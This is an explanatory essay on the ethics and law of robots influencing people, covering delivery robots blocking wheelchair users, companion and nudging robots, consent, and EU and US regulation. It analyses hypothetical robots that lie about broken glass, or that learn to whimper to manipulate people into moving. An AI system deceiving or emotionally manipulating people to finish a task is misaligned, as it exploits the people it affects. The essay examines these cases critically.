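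People in Tallinn called the robots "cute", "adorable" and "little guy", and praised them for working tirelessly. At Christmas, some had stickers that made them look like reindeer. Dobrosovestnova was thinking critically about hidden labour at the time, but still felt sorry for robots standing in the rain and cheered them on at crossings. The robots in the Mineta Transportation Institute's report had faces on the front that smiled or frowned.

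Looking friendly is not manipulation in itself. A robot shaped like a rounded white box doesn't give anyone a false belief, and it is less alarming to meet on a dark street than a bare metal frame.

Helplessness is more complicated because it can be real. A robot whose wheels are spinning in the snow is stuck, and anyone who sees it learns something true. There may also be a person to feel sorry for. One of Yu and colleagues' helpers was concerned that "someone's delivery is going to be late", which is a good reason to help. Another helper "felt bad for" the robot itself. On the trickery account of manipulation, a designer who sets out to make people feel sorry for the robot is doing what the pleading cleaning robot did, but using posture instead of words.

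Yu and colleagues' design shows how easily a robot's request for help can mix explanation with emotional appeal. They wanted people to bend down and see the obstacle from the robot's position, which is a sensible way to explain the problem. But one helper said that being at the robot's level felt like being with a puppy, and three others compared the robot to a child.

The researchers also staged the robot's uncertainty. The puddle was safe to cross, and they could have driven the robot through it at any time. Four people said they had helped partly because they thought their answers would train the robot, but a person was steering it. A university ethics committee approved the study, and little harm came of it. A company that faked the same difficulty would give people a false reason to work for it.

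Companies might have a motive to make their robots seem to need help when they don't. Ten of the people interviewed trusted the robot more after seeing its uncertainty, and Yu and colleagues suggest that showing such weaknesses could ease public fears about robots. If that works, a robot that occasionally needs help may be better for business than one that never does. A fair rule would let a robot show that it is stuck only when it is, and ask for help only when it can't easily manage alone.

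Cuteness can also make it harder to complain on someone else's behalf. Someone made this point sarcastically in one of the Tallinn posts: "Nothing with a cute face could ever be problematic, right?"

### People who cannot step aside

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A Starship robot was sitting on the kerb ramp on the far side and didn't move as the walk signal ended. In an account carried by the National Center on Disability and Journalism, Ackerman describes sitting in the road as the traffic light turned green. Ackerman eventually forced the wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp, which was painful and could have left it stuck halfway.

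The same day, The Pitt News reported in *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) that the university had halted the trial. According to The Spoon, another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had said earlier that month that a Starship robot blocked her on a pavement. Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots were back on campus that Friday.

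The robots waited on kerb ramps because they need them to cross the road on wheels. Wheelchair users need the ramps for the same reason, so a robot could block their way without anyone having been careless. Someone on foot would have stepped onto the kerb a metre to the side, perhaps without noticing that the robot was in the way.

Girma (2020), a deafblind disability rights lawyer, describes waiting with a guide dog for a robot to recognise a pedestrian and roll away. The robot stayed where it was, and the dog sat down. Guide dogs learn to lead people round many obstacles, but this one hadn't been trained to deal with robots.

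An average can hide cases like these almost completely. Suppose a robot at a crossing delays 999 people by 2 seconds each and leaves one wheelchair user in the road for 40 seconds. The average delay is 2.04 seconds, compared with 2 seconds without the wheelchair user, and no company would notice the difference.

Adding up everyone's time doesn't solve the problem either. If waiting clear of the ramp delayed the robot by 5 seconds at each of 1,000 crossings, it would lose 5,000 seconds to save one person 40. A robot that gave that person's time the same weight as its own, like the fairer version of the merging car, would therefore keep blocking the ramp. The calculation goes wrong because it measures delay, when the real problem is the danger of being hit by a car. It also treats each encounter as separate, although a wheelchair user who lives on the route may face the same robots every day.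 If that person starts avoiding the street, the recorded delays go down even though the person is worse off.

Robots should follow a firm rule here rather than calculate what to do each time. They should not stop on kerb ramps, and they should leave enough room for a wheelchair wherever they wait. This may delay the robot by a few seconds, but a robot stopped in the wrong place can block somebody's only way out of the road.

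The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center describes a later incident in Jersey City, apparently in 2025, in which a cyclist was injured in a collision with a delivery robot made by Avride. The robot seemed to leave the scene until a bystander stopped it. On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed several delivery robots from the company Coco clustered on a pavement. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco said an error had made the robots change route simultaneously as they left their station. The company apologised for the inconvenience.

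The report from Chicago doesn't mention anyone in a wheelchair. The cluster of robots may have only inconvenienced a runner, but it could have made the street impassable for someone who couldn't step off the kerb. An apology for an error also suits Chicago better than it would have suited Pittsburgh, where the robots caused the trouble by waiting in their usual place.

### When courtesy becomes expected

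*Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* points out that where formal traffic rules are lacking, pedestrians rely on social norms to work out who goes first. Robots that depend on those norms may change them. In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) argue that people develop new norms to cope with what a machine can't do, and may end up with norms they would never have chosen. This can happen even if the robot follows every existing norm its designers could think of.

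Their examples involve robot nurses and voice assistants. Patients with a robot nurse would have to remember which requests it can't handle and call a human for those. People who use voice assistants get used to giving blunt commands, and some researchers have found that the habit carries over into conversation with other people. On a pavement, the equivalent would be learning that a robot can't squeeze past, step into the road for a moment or return a favour, so the person always has to move aside.

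Stepping aside for robots could become normal without anyone approving of it. Coggins and Steinert also discuss cases in which people follow a norm only because they think everyone else supports it. If each pedestrian sees the others stepping aside, they may all conclude that the robots are welcome. That is a good reason to take seriously Pelikan and colleagues' warning that people can accommodate the robots without accepting them.

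People could also come to be blamed for not helping robots, which would make helping less of a favour. *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (2024) describes a randomised experiment on whether seeing people help robots, or robots help people, makes observers more inclined to think that people should help. It concludes that observation and conformity can establish such norms. In an interview published by Temple University (2026), the researcher Lindsay Ouellette lists types of robot abuse that include kicking, graffiti and "simply not helping" a robot that is stuck. Ouellette may intend this only as a category for research, but it groups people who walk past a company's machine with people who kick it. The writer of one of the Tallinn posts had already scolded somebody for filming a struggling robot instead of helping it.

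The norm could also move in the other direction. Pedestrians may learn that these robots always stop, as Millard-Ball expected them to learn about self-driving cars, and no longer make room for them. Both predictions are guesses for now, since most of the field studies lasted days and norms take years to settle.

Some people are already contesting them. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, reports the arrest of a retired professor who was protesting against the robots in her neighbourhood. Coggins and Steinert use the term *norm entrepreneurs* for people who break a norm and so show others that they can too. They add that nobody can tell at the time whether such a person is just misbehaving or is ahead of a change in the norm. One protester's arrest doesn't mean that ordinary pedestrians have to step aside. But if the police start protecting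 the robots' passage, making room for them will be less of a courtesy than it was in Milton Keynes.

### Showing who owns the robot and what it is for

Pedestrians can complain directly to a human courier, but when a delivery robot annoys them, it is often unclear whom to tell. *FIT Guidelines* (Høystad, 2026), a set of design guidelines from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, proposes that a robot in a public space show bystanders what it is doing and who is responsible for it.

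Four of the eight guidelines concern ownership. The robot should legibly display the operator's name, a way to reach someone who can control it, signs that people maintain it, and proof of any official approval. Høystad compares this to scaffolding, which displays a company's name and number so that neighbours know whom to call. The other four guidelines concern purpose. The robot should make clear whether it is moving or waiting, roughly where it is going, what kind of job it does, and how it benefits the people around it.

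Høystad also says that a robot may show that it is heading for a café but shouldn't reveal which home it is delivering to. Nor should it have a fake hatch to suggest human oversight, or present a modest service as a gift to the community.

Høystad showed 62 people AI-generated images of robots that followed the guidelines and robots that didn't. The first group got significantly higher acceptance ratings, and the cues made the robots' owner and purpose clearer. The clarity result is more useful than the acceptance result, because people may accept a well-labelled robot in a picture and still resent it when it blocks their way. A company could also use a reassuring badge to win approval that its robots don't deserve.

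Labels would also make requests for help more honest. Some of the people who walked past Yu and colleagues' robot thought they weren't allowed to touch it. A label could give them permission and name the company they would be helping. Some would then decide that a restaurant chain could deal with its own stuck deliveries, and the company would get less help. The label would still be justified, because those people would be refusing for a reason that had been hidden from them. One person in Tallinn wondered whether the robot was asking or "a low-wage worker asking remotely", and other passers-by might well want to know that before deciding whether to help.

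Coggins (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, asks how robots could leave people alone. People signal that they don't want company by holding up a newspaper, standing in a circle with their backs outwards or hurrying along with their eyes fixed ahead. Coggins thinks robots should respect these signals, and uses Dobrosovestnova's term for this, "designing for non-interaction". Some of the suggestions, such as keeping a robot in one place, wouldn't work for a delivery robot. But a stuck robot could display its request silently and speak only to someone who had come over to look.

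Disclosure works best when people have time to use it. A neighbour whom the robots wake every night can look up the number and complain, but Ackerman needed the ramp to be clear before the traffic started moving.

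## How robots that persuade or keep company differ

Most people who step around a delivery robot probably soon forget it, but a robot in someone's home can influence the same person every day for years. Much of the research on the ethics of robot influence is about robots with this kind of long-term contact. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 papers on healthcare, education and private homes, and excludes service and transport robots. Its first list of concerns includes users becoming attached to a robot, depending on it or being influenced by it, but mentions bystanders only as people whose privacy a robot invades. Only some of the standards in this research also suit a robot that just needs people to move out of its way.

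### Nudging people to be fairer

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a *nudge* as something that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or making any option much more costly. A cash machine that returns the card before the money nudges customers not to leave the card behind. In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin ask whether it is ethical to build companion robots that nudge their owners to treat other people more justly.

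The designer must start with a standard of justice. Borenstein and Arkin use John Rawls's as an example, under which inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, and the worst off in particular. The robot then looks for situations where the standard applies and responds with small social signals. It smiles when a child shares a toy and looks disappointed when the child refuses. It checks an adult's calendar for a free evening and suggests helping with a literacy campaign. If a child has been sitting alone in front of the television for hours while a parent works, it taps the parent. The parent can go back to work, but may feel a little guilty.

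One objection is that this is paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Weak paternalism stops people from harming themselves when they would have chosen differently if they had known more or thought more clearly. Strong paternalism overrides a choice they made knowingly, as a motorcycle helmet law does. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges as weak paternalism, but that defence doesn't cover most of what the justice robot does, because it benefits the lonely child and the literacy students rather than the person it nudges. Borenstein and Arkin concede that their proposal goes beyond paternalism. They also discuss *moral paternalism*, which aims to keep people from becoming morally worse, and which critics may see as tampering with who someone is.

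They reply that people are forgetful and distracted, so some nudging is justifiable. They add that a robot may be less invasive than a drug that alters someone's moral outlook, because its owner can switch it off. They also would not let a government force anyone to live with one. But if the nudges work, the owner will have formed new habits, which may remain after the robot is switched off. An owner who hasn't noticed the nudges also has no reason to switch it off.

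Borenstein and Arkin describe three possible designs. An *opt in* robot nudges only if its owner has chosen this. An *opt out* robot nudges until the owner changes the setting, which many people never do. A *no way out* robot nudges without letting the owner turn this off, just as drivers can't turn off the speed limiters in some cars. They don't choose between these designs, but opting in is the easiest to defend. An owner who turns on reminders to be more generous has made other people's good one of their own aims, and the robot is helping them pursue it.

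Even then, agreeing to the aim doesn't mean agreeing to every method. In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin (2016) imagine a robot that knows its owner's family history of heart disease and suggests a heart charity. It could show "sad eyes" if the owner doesn't donate, and time its appeal for a "vulnerable moment". They warn that some users might give away money they need for bills. Someone who asked for reminders about charity has hardly agreed to let a robot wait until they feel low to ask for a donation.

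### A companion that seems to care

Suppose an older woman who lives alone is given a robot dog. It turns towards her voice, wags its tail when she strokes it and sulks if she ignores it. After a few months she talks to it every day and worries about leaving it alone. Sony once advertised its AIBO robot dog as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) reports that the company Tombot is seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for its robot dog, Jennie.

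In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) argued that giving lonely older people such companions is unethical. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The most important benefits of a robot pet depend on the owner mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
2. The robot feels nothing, so the owner gets these benefits only through self-deception.
3. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately.
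4. It is therefore wrong to design robots that presuppose or encourage the self-deception.

Sparrow thinks that much of the value of a pet comes from sharing experiences with it, and that a robot has no experiences to share. Sparrow accepts that a robot could still comfort people, and that one with warm fur and enough engineering might relax them just as stroking a real animal does.

The first step in the argument is the weakest. Lazar (2016) agrees that getting comfort from a robot pet involves giving in to a fiction, but treats this as the older person's choice. Film audiences give in to fictions too, and we don't usually think they are failing in a duty to see the world accurately. The woman with the robot dog may likewise know that it is a robot and enjoy pretending otherwise.

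This reply works less well for someone with dementia, who may not know there is a fiction to give in to. The HRI Value Compass, a design tool by Abbo and colleagues, notes on its *Autonomy* page that researchers have described Paro, a robot seal used in dementia care, as emotionally persuasive to the point of manipulation, especially for users who can't fully recognise that it is artificial. Attachment can also cause trouble without any false belief. The woman may know the dog is a machine and still cancel a visit to her sister because she doesn't want to leave it.

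Another objection to companion robots applies even if they deceive no one. Sparrow and Sparrow (*In the Hands of Machines*, 2006) predict that pressure to cut costs in aged care would lead homes to replace staff with robots, so residents would see fewer people. Lazar suggests that a robot pet can bring people together by giving them something to talk about. Both could be right, since a robot that starts conversations in a well-staffed home might replace them in a badly staffed one.

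Very little of this applies to the cleaning robot in the station. Even if it pretends to be a poor cleaner, the traveller has to believe or feel something for only a few seconds, and nobody's social life depends on the robot.

### What users can consent to

Unlike the traveller at the locker, the owner of a companion robot has agreed to have it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that this agreement is worth less than it appears. Informed consent, as doctors and medical researchers use the term, requires that people understand what they are agreeing to and decide for themselves, and social robots cause problems with both.

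Robots that persuade or keep company are hard to understand because their appearance is a poor guide to what they can do. A robot that closes its eyes may still be watching through a camera elsewhere on its body. Manufacturers can explain this, but people may still react to the face. Berzuk and colleagues compare the bonds people form with robots to the one-sided attachments viewers form with television characters they know don't exist. This makes it harder to accuse every owner of self-deception, as Sparrow does, but it also means that telling owners the truth won't protect them from becoming attached.

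Robots can also interfere with the decision itself. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did a dull, repetitive task and knew they could stop at any time. When they tried to stop, a robot urged them to go on, and nearly half continued. Some said afterwards that they hadn't thought the robot could respond to anything unexpected. They felt the social pressure a person might exert, but didn't think they could reason with the robot as they would with a person.

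If Berzuk and colleagues are right, users and bystanders differ less than it seems, because many users haven't given informed consent either. But users can still reconsider. The woman with the robot dog can ask her family about it, read other owners' complaints and send it back next month, while the traveller has a few seconds to decide and will probably never see the robot again.

On the other hand, a traveller asked to move a suitcase has much less to understand than someone using a companion robot. Doctors have to explain an operation because patients can't judge the risks, but anyone can judge how much trouble it is to move a suitcase. A polite request to step aside therefore doesn't need the kind of consent that a companion robot does, as long as the robot asking will accept a refusal. A vehicle that might not stop is different, because a pedestrian can't judge the risk by looking at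 it.

### Robots that learn about one person

Consent becomes harder still when a robot keeps learning about its owner. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) distinguish *adaptation*, in which a robot responds to its surroundings or to people in general, from *personalisation*, in which it builds a model of one individual. A cleaning robot that slows down near anyone standing still is adapting, while a home robot that learns its owner gives in more easily when tired is personalising.

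Andriella and colleagues say a robot manipulates people when it exploits how they think or feel in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives rather than the interests people would endorse on reflection. They say influence may be acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for an informed refusal. They add that a company can't detect manipulation by measuring how much people use or obey a robot, since a manipulative robot may score very well on both.

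This account suits companion robots better than task-driven ones. A cleaning robot that gives a traveller a true reason and then waits serves its operator's goals, not the traveller's, so it fails the first of the three conditions. But it isn't manipulating the traveller, because it doesn't exploit anything. The conditions about transparency and refusal also apply to task-driven robots, and they matter more there because such a robot can't make up for breaking them by doing the person some good.

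### The comparison point by point

| | Nudging robot | Companion robot | Task-driven robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose end it serves | The owner's, or other people's if it nudges towards charity | The owner's wish for company, and the seller's profits | The operator's or customer's |
| Whether the person chose the encounter | The owner chose the robot, but perhaps not every nudge | Usually, though a relative or care home may have chosen it | Rarely |
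| How long it lasts | Months or years | Often years | Usually seconds, though people may meet many such robots |
| What the robot knows about the person | Habits, plans, perhaps moods | Routines, moods, sometimes secrets | Usually little beyond where they are and how they are moving |
| Whether the person can leave | Yes, if they know about the nudges and can switch them off | Yes, but they may be too attached to want to | Usually, unless they need the space the robot is in |
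| What typically goes wrong | Someone else's values steer the owner, or the robot presses at a weak moment | Dependence, false beliefs about being cared for, less human contact | Lost time, pressure, danger to people who can't move away |
| What remedy fits | Opting in, visible nudges, limits on profiling and timing | Honesty about what it is, regular human contact, a plan for when it is withdrawn | A refusal that works, clear signals, firm limits on the cost to strangers |

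Different kinds of robots need different remedies. A settings menu helps someone who owns a nudging robot, but not a stranger who meets one in a hallway. A plan for withdrawing the robot matters only if somebody will miss it. When Sony stopped making AIBO in 2006, many owners thought of theirs as part of the family, but people are unlikely to miss a cleaning robot that once asked them to move.

The two kinds of robot can also be hard to leave for different reasons, and an off switch addresses neither. A companion's owner can switch it off in a second but may find this painful. The traveller would be glad to be rid of the cleaning robot but can't leave without abandoning the locker.

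### Whether task-driven influence is less troubling

Robots that influence people only to get a task done probably pose less risk than companion robots. The worst harms companion robots might cause, such as dependence or isolation, take time and repeated contact. A cleaning robot needs nothing more from a traveller once the floor is clear, and it doesn't need to know or change what the traveller cares about. Andriella and colleagues agree that the effects of short encounters are generally easier to reverse.

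They add, though, that "brevity is no guarantee of mildness", because a brief encounter can lead people to trust or adopt a robot when they shouldn't. The point is more obvious with robots on roads and pavements, which need only a moment to hit someone or leave a wheelchair user stuck in traffic.

Task-driven robots probably also change people's values in some cases. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, point out that people often form preferences as a result of what they have done. Their further claim that any change in behaviour caused by a robot leads to new preferences is too strong, since somebody who moves a suitcase once may form none. But Borenstein and Arkin mention research suggesting that owning a Roomba makes people want to be cleaner, although its task is only to vacuum. Delivery robots may similarly create new norms on pavements that change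 what people want as well as what they do. A change in values is unlikely after a single encounter but could develop over years of repeated ones.

The opposing argument is that task-driven robots offer people less in return. A companion robot is at least meant to benefit its owner, even if it disappoints, whereas the cleaning robot was never meant to benefit this traveller in particular, and the traveller never agreed to deal with it. Borenstein and Arkin's ten questions for judging a nudge include whether the act it leads to would benefit the person and whether the person would see it as a benefit. For a task-driven robot, the answer to both is usually no.

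These arguments are compatible, because one is about how much harm the influence does and the other is about how it could be justified. A task-driven robot usually does less harm than a bad companion, but it has a weaker justification for any harm it does. It can therefore ask for a few seconds of a stranger's time, but not much more. A robot that helps its owner stop smoking could reasonably be much more persistent, if the owner had asked it to be.

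### Why the person's own good is no defence

Suppose a robot talks its owner into a half-hour walk every day. The person who gives up the time also gets the better health, and may later be glad that the robot insisted. That benefit gives the owner a reason to accept the lost time, so it can justify the persuasion, though not every method of persuading.

A traveller who moves for a cleaning robot is inconvenienced, while other people get nearly all of the benefit. If the traveller misses a train as a result, the robot's operator can't say that moving was for the traveller's own good.

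The justice robot is similar when it nudges people to help others. If its owner opted in, the robot is helping them be the kind of person they want to be. Otherwise it needs another justification, such as the needs of the people it helps. Borenstein and Arkin's *no way out* design is justified entirely by the good of society, so it is more like a task-driven robot than its friendly manner suggests.

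A better defence of task-driven robots is that people have to share space fairly. People in a corridor make room for each other, and a robot can have a claim to some of that room through the people it works for. This defence doesn't depend on an agreement. As Berzuk and colleagues note in discussing the law, people don't have to sign anything to be entitled to expect that strangers on the street won't harm them.

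Fair sharing sets limits that an appeal to the person's own good does not. The robot may ask for only as much room as a person on the same errand reasonably could. It has to give way when someone else has a better claim, and its route shouldn't keep imposing on the same people. Within those limits it may say "excuse me" or move slowly into a gap, but it may not lie or make threats, because a fair claim to the corridor doesn't include a right to deceive or frighten the people in it.

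The defence doesn't cover a robot that needs someone to press a lift button, because that person isn't taking up space the robot needs. The robot is asking for a favour, which the person is free to refuse.

One fair objection is that bystanders never agreed to share their pavements with robots. A human porter has a right to be in the corridor, but a company's robot is there only because somebody let it in. Polite behaviour by the robot doesn't answer this objection. The people who use a place should have some say in whether robots work there, and any robots that do should share the space fairly.

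### When a robot uses affection to clear a room

In practice, these categories can overlap. Suppose a home robot keeps its owner company and also vacuums. The owner takes a minute on average to leave the living room when the robot asks, but only 20 seconds when it droops by the door and whimpers. If the robot is trained only to minimize time, it will learn to whimper. With one cleaning a day, whimpering saves about four hours a year.

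The influence is task-driven, because the robot whimpers only to get the floor clear. But the whimper works because the owner has grown fond of the robot as a companion. The owner also wants the floor clean, so the robot arguably serves the owner's ends, which can't be said of the robot at the station.

That claim justifies asking, perhaps twice, but not whimpering, which is the same false appeal to pity that the station robot made to a stranger. In some ways it is worse here, because the robot has had months to learn what works on this owner, who is less likely to be suspicious of a friend. The robot could instead appeal to what the owner wants by saying, "You asked me to finish this room before your guests arrive. Can I start?"

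An owner who knows about the whimper and finds it funny could choose to leave it on as a shared joke. The situation is different if a son bought the robot and set its cleaning schedule but lives elsewhere, while his mother lives with it. She loves the robot the way an owner loves a companion robot, and she gets out of her chair when it whimpers, but she has no more say over its task than a bystander.

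Andriella and colleagues recommend restricting emotional appeals unless "users or key stakeholders" explicitly allow them. In this family, that wording could let the son give permission for his mother. If she can decide for herself, she should be the one to give permission, because the robot would be using her affection. If she can't, for example because of dementia, her son may need to make many decisions about the robot, but saving the robot 40 seconds is a poor reason to upset her.

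Robots can also use personal information to influence strangers. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that drew on passers-by's cultural background in choosing how to ask them for help. People went on helping it for nearly 30% longer. The robot used this information even though the encounter was short and its only purpose was to get help with its task. Speaking to people in their own language so that they can understand the request is courteous, but choosing words because people from that background find them hard to refuse puts pressure on them, and a passer-by has no way to tell that the robot is doing it.

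## What the law and professional standards forbid

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. The ban probably doesn't cover most robots that trick strangers into moving, because it applies only when the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Simpler right-of-way rules give bystanders more protection, but legislators wrote them for streets rather than station hallways.

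### A lie about broken glass

Suppose the cleaning robot that always picks the fastest way to get people to move tells the traveller at the lockers, "Please step back, there is broken glass here." There is no glass, but the traveller steps back for ten seconds, the robot cleans the spot, and the traveller goes on packing.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point. On this reading, a company breaks the ban if, and only if, it supplies or uses an AI system that employs a forbidden technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and significant harm results or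 is likely to.

The technique is the easiest part to establish. The Act forbids subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the Commission takes deception to include giving people false information that misleads them and undermines their free choice. The robot's sentence about glass fits that description, even though no engineer meant the robot to lie. The Commission points out that a system may learn to deceive people because doing so improves its performance, so applying the Act doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute about whether a machine without intentions can manipulate anyone. A robot that sobbed until people moved might also be using a forbidden technique, since manipulative techniques include some that people notice but can't resist.

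The Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour, rather than a minor influence, before it counts as distortion. It borrows from EU consumer law, where a regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. An average traveller who hears about broken glass will step back, and would otherwise have stayed put. The company could reply that stepping back for ten seconds is a minor change.

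The company has a weaker case on whether the decision was impaired. Under the Commission's definition, people make an informed decision when they understand their options and the risks and benefits of each. This traveller moved only because they believed in a risk that didn't exist. A regulator would find the impairment serious if it looked at how completely the lie misled the traveller, but might not if it looked at how little was at stake.

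This case almost certainly doesn't meet the ban's requirement of significant harm. The Commission's examples of significant physical harm are injuries, deaths, serious effects on health and the destruction of property, and it doesn't expect bruises or temporary discomfort to qualify. Psychological and financial harm also count, but the traveller lost only ten seconds. The Commission accepts that a system can deceive people on purpose and still fall outside the ban if it is unlikely to do them significant harm.

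It could be illegal for a robot to shout falsely that there was a fire in a packed hall, because its operator could foresee that somebody might get hurt in the rush. A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. This ban also requires significant harm, but the Commission treats some harms as significant for children or disabled people that would not be for others, so a robot that had learned to frighten children out of its way would be more likely to break it.

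Repetition makes the answer less certain. The Commission tells regulators to consider scale and cumulative effects, and says brief, reversible effects may count for less "unless they occur frequently". This guidance could help someone who works beside the lockers and hears the lie every day. It helps less when thousands of travellers each hear the lie once, because the Commission also wants the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case".

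A lawyer might do better by arguing that false warnings teach people to ignore true ones. A traveller who had stopped believing the robot could walk into real glass, and the Commission asks regulators to consider indirect and systemic harm. But causation would be difficult to show, because the Act requires the harm to come from behaviour that the deception distorted. The company would say that this traveller was hurt by ignoring the robot.

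The ban is also a poor fit for a vehicle that might not stop for pedestrians. Hitting someone is a significant harm, but a company that openly announces the risk isn't deceiving anybody, and the people hit are those who didn't change their behaviour in response to the threat.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act but did not change Article 5(1)(a). It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

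A less noticed change could affect robots more. The AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes software that keeps certain products safe or would endanger people if it failed, if an outside body must assess the product. For machines, the amendment moves most of these duties to machinery law. The new Article 2(2), printed beside the old wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, lists the only parts of the Act that still apply to high-risk AI in these machines, and Article 5 is not among them.

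Read literally, this would exempt high-risk AI in machines from the ban on manipulation. Legislators probably didn't intend that, and a court might well read the Act differently. The exemption also wouldn't normally cover software that only chooses what a robot says, because the amendment excludes software used solely for convenience or efficiency from the safety category, unless its failure would endanger someone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that inconvenience without a safety hazard isn't endangerment.

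But if one learned system both steers the robot and chooses its sentences, that system may be high-risk because bad steering could injure people. On the literal reading, the ban would then not cover the robot's lies.

### Machines that cause stress

EU machinery law comes closer to protecting bystanders as such. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive and, as adopted, applies from 20 January 2027. Annex III requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts and to address the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. This covers both machines that work with people and machines that only share a space with them.

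This duty doesn't depend on deception or significant harm, and it applies to the traveller at the locker, who shares a space with the robot. A manufacturer whose robot lurches at people or presses on their backs without warning would have to take into account the fright as well as any bruises. The Annex's ergonomics requirements are narrower. They require manufacturers to minimise stress on the *operator*, and to have autonomous machines tell operators what they are about to do. They don't cover the traveller, who isn't operating anything but has at least as much need to know.

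Even the broader duty doesn't cover most of what is wrong with the lie about glass. A robot that lies calmly and pleasantly may cause less stress than an honest one that approaches in silence. Lost time isn't a safety risk either, so a manufacturer could meet the requirement with a gentle robot that lies to people so it can always go through the gap first.

The Commission must also add requirements for high-risk AI to the Annex, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. They will cover only high-risk systems, so they are unlikely to apply to software that just picks a robot's sentences.

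### Who has to give way on a pavement

American laws on delivery robots regulate interference directly. Under the Arizona State Legislature's *Operation requirements*, a robot must yield to pedestrians or at least not obstruct their right of way, and must "not unreasonably interfere with other traffic, including pedestrians". The company must monitor or control the robot to prevent such interference. Under the Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), a robot on a pavement has a pedestrian's rights and duties, except that it "must yield the right-of-way to pedestrians" and must not unreasonably interfere with them.

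These rules don't require proof that the robot deceived or injured anyone. A robot that keeps rolling at someone until they jump aside has failed to yield, whatever its software was designed to do. A company can argue about what is "unreasonable", and a few seconds' delay probably isn't. It would have less room to argue in Washington, D.C., where the Code of the District of Columbia's *Personal delivery device operation* requires that a robot "not interfere with pedestrian or bicycle traffic", with no mention of reasonableness. Taken literally, that would forbid much of what delivery robots do on a busy pavement, including stopping abruptly in front of people.

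The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, in its text of July 2026, gives a robot on a pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The robot may not block a public right of way, which should rule out waiting on a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs. But it has no express duty to yield to people on foot, so when a robot and a person reach a narrow gap together, the law treats them roughly as it would two pedestrians, however trivial the robot's errand. Each robot must carry a number and a clearly visible means of identifying its operator, so that pedestrians can tell whom to complain about.

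A duty to yield also protects people less than it seems to, because people tend to yield first. The window cleaner in England stopped work and made room, so the robot never had to yield. The rules also mainly cover movement. A robot that stops, lies about broken glass and sets off once the pavement is clear has arguably yielded to everyone. A court could still find that the lie breached the vaguer duty not to interfere unreasonably, which makes that duty more useful here.

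Some laws regulate the sounds robots make. In Georgia, according to FindLaw's text of March 2024, a delivery robot must make a sound when it comes within six feet of a pedestrian. This is presumably to warn people, but a beep from behind also gets them to move over. Fiedler, who studies the ethics of robots in public spaces in Berlin, describes a stricter approach there in *What's appropriate?!*. Robots in traffic may use sound only as a warning, and need a special permit to speak. That would stop a robot from lying to pedestrians or pleading with them. It would also let the robot beep but not say "Excuse me, could I get past?" and wait for an answer, which is the most respectful way to get through.

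### Who has to give way at a crossing

The Revised Code of Washington's *Sidewalks, crosswalks* requires drivers to yield to pedestrians, cyclists and delivery robots on a pavement. It also requires delivery robots to yield to pedestrians and cyclists on pavements and crossings.

The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Pedestrian laws & safety* explains that nearly every intersection is a legal crossing, marked or not. Drivers there must stop for people who are crossing and stay stopped, so a self-driving car that creeps towards someone to hurry them along is breaking the law even if it never touches them. Drivers must always yield at crossings to anyone using a wheelchair, a white cane or a service animal. A car programmed with even a tiny chance of not stopping would by design sometimes break these rules, and its maker couldn't defend it by showing that the chance was small.

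Away from crossings, pedestrians must yield to cars, but that doesn't entitle a driver to hit someone who fails to yield. Drivers must take all necessary precautions to avoid injuring disabled pedestrians in particular.

### What professional codes ask for

Professional codes could cover conduct too minor for the law, such as lying to a stranger about broken glass, but none of the four relevant documents is binding.

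| Document | Status | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Riek and Howard's code | A proposal by two academics, 2014 | People in general, with a few protections for users only |
| UK principles of robotics | Non-binding principles published through a research funder, 2011 | People in general, but the rule on deception is about vulnerable users |
| BS 8611 | A voluntary British guide, 2016, revised in 2023 | Users and the wider public |
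| IEEE P7008 | A project to write a standard, begun in 2017 | Users |

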